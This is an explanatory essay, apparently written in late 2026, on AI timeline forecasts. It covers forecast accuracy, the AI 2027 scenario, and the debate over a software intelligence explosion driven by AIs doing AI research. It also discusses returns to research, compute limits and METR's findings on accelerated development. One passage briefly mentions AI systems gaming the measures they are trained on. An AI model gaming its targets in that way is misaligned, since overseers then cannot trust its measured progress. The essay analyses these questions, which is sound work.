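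How much a success would show about an AI's ability depends on the test conditions. Patel's summary doesn't mention a limit on practice or say whether the AI may read a guide. An AI that finishes each game after a thousand attempts would be impressive, but it wouldn't meet the survey's milestone of playing a random game like a novice within ten minutes. Some games also have no obvious end. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of the western *Red Dead Redemption*, where individual missions have clear goals but it is much less clear what winning the whole game would mean.

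Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, whereas researchers in the 2016 survey expected this in 2022. If he is right, it will have taken about twice as long as they expected, while some of the mathematics on their list came decades early.

### Recent forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

Outside games, forecasts made in 2025 have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 review compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two benchmarks in this table.

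| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
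| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks he misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling annually, it will be 8% after one more year and 32% after three. People naturally expect it to gain another two points each year instead, which would put it at only 10% after three years. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but by then that forecast will already be much too low.

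The largest error was in mathematics. The median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, counts the problem as apparently solved, though formal validation may take several years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

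Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for two programming benchmarks were also close. The median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The survey's FrontierMath forecast was better than Todd's, which came several months later and was for a date one year further away.

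The errors in Todd's table also have shared causes. Better training of reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and more capable models helped raise revenue. The five low forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than five unrelated errors would be. Forecasters who underestimated progress for 2026 could still overestimate it for 2028 if it slows.

### How AI 2027 has held up

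The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Citing the group's own assessment, he says events have since moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would happen between about February and September 2027.

A single figure for overall pace hides large differences between measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also speeds up sharply once AI does most AI research, so its early chapters are much easier to match than its later ones. Events have stayed close to it for eighteen months, which is decent evidence that it was based on a sound understanding of the trends of 2025. But most of the acceleration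 it is famous for comes in the part that nobody can grade yet.

Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts later, then earlier. In January 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian story. The group then expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. By November it thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence can justify changes that large, but the January dates lasted only a few months before the group began moving them earlier.

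*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. Treating 2027 as their original median makes their forecast look less accurate than it was.

### Forecasts that ran too early

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI gave dates that were too early, including Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger also counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss.

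In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage, so his advice about training was clearly bad. AI Forecast Ledger also grades his forecast as wrong, but its evidence is about employment, and Hinton's claim was about who reads scans better. AI could be better at that and still leave radiologists plenty of work, because they also talk to doctors and decide what an unusual finding means for a patient.

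Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes showed a similar split. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that they had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The author warned that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly.

"Economic indicators" can mean the revenue of AI companies or measures of the whole economy, such as GDP and total employment. Forecasters in 2025 underestimated AI companies' revenue, so benchmark progress has had some commercial effect. But Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or total employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. A company can pay for an AI model long before it reorganises its work around the model, and $100 billion in revenue is small next to the output of the world economy.

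### Applying the record to AGI

Recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow, so a reader might want to move AGI forecasts earlier. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% after about 13 months, roughly a quarter of the predicted time. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Cutting that 24-year wait to a quarter would give 2032.

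The record of earlier forecasts doesn't justify using this calculation to move AGI dates earlier. FrontierMath problems suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check their answers. LEAP's definition of AGI covers most of the work in every non-physical occupation, and much of that work can't be checked this way. A correction based on Hinton's forecast about radiologists or Musk's predicted dates would move the AGI date later. The record does support earlier dates for tasks with clear scores, especially over the next year or two, but this matters for AGI mainly to the extent that automating those tasks helps automate the rest of the work.

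Forecasts of AGI dates also have no record of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys, the first from 1972, that had asked when human-level AI would arrive. Every combined forecast gave a date after 2030, so none of those dates has passed. An individual forecast of an early date, such as Musk's, can be proved wrong if the date passes without AGI, but nobody can measure how far off it was until people agree that AGI has arrived.

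Some better tests will come at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If they don't, that will count only slightly against him, because he gives that outcome nearly even odds. Erdil's forecast about Steam should be easier to check, if people first agree on which games have an ending and how much practice the AI is allowed.

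## The assumptions behind disagreement over AGI dates

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel expected when he brought them together in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs do AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Each round of research produces better AIs, which speed up the next round, and this continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance within about three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both accepted that the gap isn't huge.

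Their dates are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Part of the gap comes from how medians work. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about how likely an explosion is. Both think an explosion would bring AGI before 2030, and that without one the chance of AGI would be negligible before 2030 and would reach 37.5% by 2040. The forecaster who gives the explosion a 55% chance has a median before 2030. The one who gives it 20% has a median of 2040, more than ten years later, because 20% plus 37.5% of the remaining 80% makes 50%.

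### Coding, desk work and all labour

A date also depends on how much work the AI has to take over. Zvi distinguishes between the time until AI has a particular ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until people can no longer alter the course of events.

| Work that AI can do | Who gave the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All coding at an AI company | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably by the end of 2027 |
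| All research at an AI company | The same | Probably 2027 |
| All white-collar work | The same | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Any job a person could do remotely | Erdil, early 2025 | About 2055 |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 |
| Every task | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | 2098 |

A company that needs no human researchers presumably needs no human programmers either, so a date for automated research also implies one for automated coding. Lifland and colleagues think all white-collar work may be automated only months after research is, because they expect the automated researchers to build whatever is still missing. The AI Impacts respondents put 56 years between the automation of every task and the automation of every occupation, although the wording of the questions probably caused much of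 that gap. The choice of definition can therefore move a forecast by decades, unless the forecaster expects an intelligence explosion, in which case it hardly matters.

Some people think the term "AGI" is no longer useful. According to Antena 3, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go. Today's systems are already fairly general, so the term no longer marks a clear boundary.

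### Returns to AI research

Whether the research loop speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists summarise the second effect in a returns parameter, r. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency (the amount of AI work a company gets from one chip) doubles r times. Doubling all past research therefore makes software four times as efficient if r = 2, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r = 0.7.

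Suppose that AIs do all the research and that the number of AI researchers rises in step with software efficiency. To double efficiency, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the company now has twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

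times as long as the last. For r = 2 this is 0.71, so the doublings come faster and faster. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so they slow down even though AIs do all the work. The dividing line is r = 1.

Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of that line. Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI put it at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI as a whole. They concluded that such a loop would probably compress more than three years of progress into one year, but was unlikely to compress more than ten. That is much slower than ten years of progress in six months.

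These figures are shaky because nobody has a good record of how much research went into each improvement. Analysts have to rely on counts of papers, staff numbers or salaries, which may not track the real effort. Researchers' computing budgets grew over the same years, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger experiments.

### Limits on experiments

That matters for the explosion, because the stock of chips stays fixed throughout it. An AI researcher can have an idea in seconds but may have to wait weeks for a training run to test it. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of only 2^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. The table compares a = 1, where chips impose no limit on experiments, with a =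 1/2. It assumes the first doubling takes six months and shows how long ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, would take.

| r | Ten doublings, no limit from experiments | Ten doublings, a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years | About 345 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 37 years |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 17 years |
| 2 | 20 months | 5 years |

A moderate limit on experiments turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one if r is 1.2, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, and keeps the pace constant if r is 2.

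People who expect an explosion reply that better software also lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This works for ideas that a company can test on a small model, but not for ideas that show their value only at the largest scale. Using data from four AI companies, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that researchers and computing power could easily replace each other under one set of assumptions. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two could hardly replace each other at all. The study therefore gives some support to both sides.

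Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its investigation at Anthropic, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR added that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't check the reasoning.

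The same article explains why METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled affected so many forecasts. METR put AI's share of the acceleration at perhaps 80%, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and said its estimate could be too high or too low. Its index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

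Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle the dispute over r, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing and nobody has yet watched AIs improve software for long on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify a high probability, and on this point he seems right. Kokotajlo's case also depends on AIs first taking over AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and on progress then accelerating a great deal. To put the chance of both above 50% within three years, he has to be fairly confident of each. For example, an 80% chance of the first and a 65% chance of the second would give 52%.

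### From checkable tasks to ordinary work

The intelligence explosion would begin with a narrow skill, AI research. That work might suit AI unusually well because so much of it produces a number that a computer can check, but most jobs are not like that. Patel is one of the clearest defenders of the view that this doesn't matter much. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030 even though he thinks today's AIs are worse than people at almost everything. He observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't be his video editor.

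His argument requires only that an AI good at research can build a successor that is good at editing video, even if it can't edit video well itself. He says GPT-6 is also narrow, yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. If AIs with a special talent for machine learning could make that much progress in a single year, the result would be a more general system, even if the AIs that built it lacked many of its abilities. Transfer here happens between generations of models, so experiments that train one model on Snake and then test it on mathematics provide little evidence about it.

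The loop still needs a target. Patel suggests several that apply to any kind of AI. One is how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is already the basic measure of progress in the first stage of training. Another is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which he considers one of the main ways people still differ from AIs. A third resembles Hassabis's Einstein Test, but with training data that stops at 1700.

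Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel quotes, thinks he skips the hard part of building AGI. In her view, most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them, and making the data and environments to go with those measures. Scores on unseen games illustrate her point, since a company could raise a model's score by training it on similar games, perhaps without making it any better at learning a new job.

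Patel answers that improvements in AI tend to spread beyond the task they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to work for images too. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. These are good examples, but they are also the successes people remember. Many methods improved only one benchmark, and human researchers had to work out which ones were useful more widely.

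He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and from generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This weakens the argument that a fixed supply of human data must stop the loop. But the study covers public datasets for the first stage of training, so it can't show whether filtering would help with skills that people rarely write down, such as how an editor decides that a scene runs too long.

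### Learning on the job

Two of the best-known gaps in current AI are continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples). A new employee may be slow in the first week and valuable after six months, but a frozen model starts each job with the same abilities, apart from any notes it can consult. Patel argued for about a year and a half that this limitation keeps AIs from being productive in real jobs.

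Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove such limitations soon after they take over, and then to produce AIs that learn quickly from all kinds of experience. In his view, continual learning therefore results from the explosion and hardly delays it. The forecast changes a great deal if continual learning has to come first. A human researcher remembers for months which experiments failed and gradually learns which ideas are worth an expensive test. Zvi notes that many people regard this "research taste" as the main thing AIs still lack. If acquiring it takes long experience, AIs may need continual learning before they can do the research that is supposed to produce continual learning.

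The evidence from inside Anthropic is consistent with both views. The Indian Express reports that the company's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. An AI assistant can double the pace of research while people still decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Getting from there to research without people might take a little more progress or a great deal.

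### The same facts, read by two colleagues

Differences in information don't explain all of this disagreement. In early 2025, Epoch AI recorded a conversation between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there and saw the same data. They compared their median estimates of when economic growth would first exceed 5% a year for several years in a row. Erdil said about 35 years, and Barnett said 10 to 15.

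They agreed that models had improved enormously at mathematics. Erdil gave this little weight, because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy and mathematics is one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to technology. He argued that most jobs require agency, by which he meant carrying out a plan competently and changing it when circumstances change. He saw some improvement there, but far less than in mathematics, and no trend he could extrapolate.

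Erdil based his theory of why agency should be hard for machines on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. He started with chess, where computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing power and software progress combined to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that, so the wide range of ability suggests that evolution never optimised humans for chess. However, nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, and hardly anyone is a thousand times better at it than the rest. A skill that varies so little has probably been under strong selection for a very long time, and engineers should expect it to be hard to match.

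Erdil admitted that there are counterexamples, and language is a serious one. Almost every adult speaks fluently, and ability varies much less than in chess, yet models learned to hold a conversation long before they could fold a shirt. Language has had far less time to evolve than movement, which may reconcile it with the theory. But the theory then predicts little about agency unless someone can determine how old agency is.

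Erdil and Barnett drew different conclusions from models' failures at games and other simple tasks. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read enough walkthroughs to tell a human player what to do. In a simpler puzzle that Erdil cited, one of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening each file costs $1. Finding the password costs $5.50 on average, so it is better not to play, but the models played and lost money. Erdil took such failures as signs of a deep gap in the models' abilities. Barnett had watched OpenAI's browser agent go round in circles on routine tasks, but he thought developers might well fix the problem within a few years.

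Barnett's reading has held up better, at least on Pokémon. Models have since finished whole Pokémon games, and GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar puzzle games more efficiently than most people. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027, so he evidently no longer regards games as the obstacle.

The two also disagreed about how many obstacles remained. Barnett pointed out that games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until they were solved, and thought that perhaps only one or two large domains were left. Erdil replied that computing had grown about a billionfold during the decade in which this happened, and that perhaps another thousandfold was possible by 2030. At the same rate of progress per increase in computing, that would be enough to solve one more domain, which might not be agency. He also expected each solved problem to reveal another that nobody had noticed.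 More obstacles would mean a later date, but neither man could prove the other wrong because nobody can list unknown obstacles.

### Starting from history or from the mechanism

Forecasters often distinguish between an outside view, which starts from how similar things have gone, and an inside view, which starts from how the thing being forecast works. No large, rich economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30% a year, so on an economic outside view, someone who had never studied AI would reasonably expect AGI to be a long way off. Before looking into the subject, Erdil might have said 200 years, and Barnett would have said the late 21st century.

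Those starting points still matter after both men have seen the same evidence. If the evidence halved each man's expected wait, from 200 years to 100 and from 70 to 35, they would still disagree by 65 years.

In November 2023, Erdil expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 40 years, and by early 2025 he said 30. Barnett asked him why he didn't "update all the way", since a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should have made it already. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his date often enough to show a bias. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes an interview from the same period in which he and Tamay Besiroglu gave dates of 2045 or later and didn't consider an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil now gives such an explosion up to a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The milestones differ slightly, but this further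 move to an earlier date makes his answer to Barnett harder to defend.

A run of revisions in one direction doesn't show where it will end, though. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later before moving them earlier, so anyone who had extended its trend in January 2026 would have predicted the wrong direction. Outside views also differ. The history of economic growth suggests a late date, while people's recent underestimates of AI benchmark results suggest an earlier one. Choosing an outside view means deciding which past events count as similar, and that requires some inside view of what AI is.

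### Chips, robots and customers

Some limits affect AI's impact on the world more than its abilities. Barnett estimated only a 70 to 80% chance that an AI as capable as people at everything, and cheap to run, would raise economic growth above 30% a year. At 75%, even if the effect were immediate, his median date for such growth would be the year by which he gives that AI a two-thirds chance of existing, because three quarters of two thirds is a half. This is why he expected the abilities in 10 to 15 years but the growth in 20 or more.

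He and Erdil both doubted that AI would have its main effect by acting as brilliant scientists in a data centre. They expected most of the value to come from huge numbers of AIs doing ordinary work, such as organising labour, extracting resources and making things. That takes far more chips than a staff of AI researchers does, and the physical work also takes robots. An intelligence explosion might produce an excellent robot design within weeks, but factories would need more time to build the robots.

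Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that the real world's enormous inertia would delay any complete change in society, according to Antena 3. In a debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argued that AI is powerful but will be slow to reshape society. Such slow change would make the date much later for anyone who defines AGI by its effects, but it would not affect a date for HLMI, which depends only on what is feasible.

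A late date for AGI doesn't imply a small effect either. In the interview where Erdil and Besiroglu dismissed the intelligence explosion, they were still convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. They had recently founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Kokotajlo, who wants AI companies to slow down, gave the same condition when he spoke to Patel. Headlines tend to omit it. If someone thinks such an AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 45%. That person thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but probably won't once the chance of a slowdown is included.

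A slowdown is now a real possibility. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Zvi says AGI will arrive later if companies or governments act to slow development. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, partly because he considers an intelligence explosion less likely.

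The condition also makes the forecast hard to grade. If the warnings persuade companies to slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, Kokotajlo could say that the warnings worked and Erdil could say that the explosion was never close, and the result would support neither of them. A forecaster could reduce the problem by publishing the probability of a slowdown and separate forecasts with and without one.

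### What would change their minds

Moving from 20% to 50% takes fairly little evidence. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, so an observation four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not would bring Erdil to even odds. If he starts from 10%, the observation would have to be nine times as likely.

The most useful evidence would come from measuring the loop directly. A company could set aside a fixed number of chips, let AIs do the research, and record how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If the doublings kept getting shorter, Erdil would lose most of his case against the explosion. If they got longer even after AIs had taken over nearly all the work, Kokotajlo should expect much slower progress in 2030. A few doublings wouldn't show how far the loop could go, but they would provide data on AI research itself, whereas the current argument relies on chess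 engines and computer vision.

Less controlled evidence may come sooner. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. Naam wants Anthropic to release as much detail about real tasks as OpenAI does. Some critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can check a company whose cooperation it depends on. If AI's share of the research kept rising while the overall pace fell back towards its old rate, that would suggest experiments or taste had become the limit. Another doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing would favour Kokotajlo's view.

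Because Kokotajlo's odds for 2027 are nearly even, the end of 2028 will be a better test. Zvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by then, provided nobody had slowed down.

Erdil already expects AI to succeed at games, so seeing it happen would now barely change his view. He would learn more from an AI that started an ordinary office job, made a beginner's mistakes and was clearly better at it after three months. Of the evidence available in 2025, he gave the most weight to revenue. In 2023 he had thought that the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about a decade, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year by July 2026. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger. If revenue kept tripling every year from that level, customers would soon be paying for much more than code and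 mathematics, and it would be hard to argue that AI couldn't do ordinary work.
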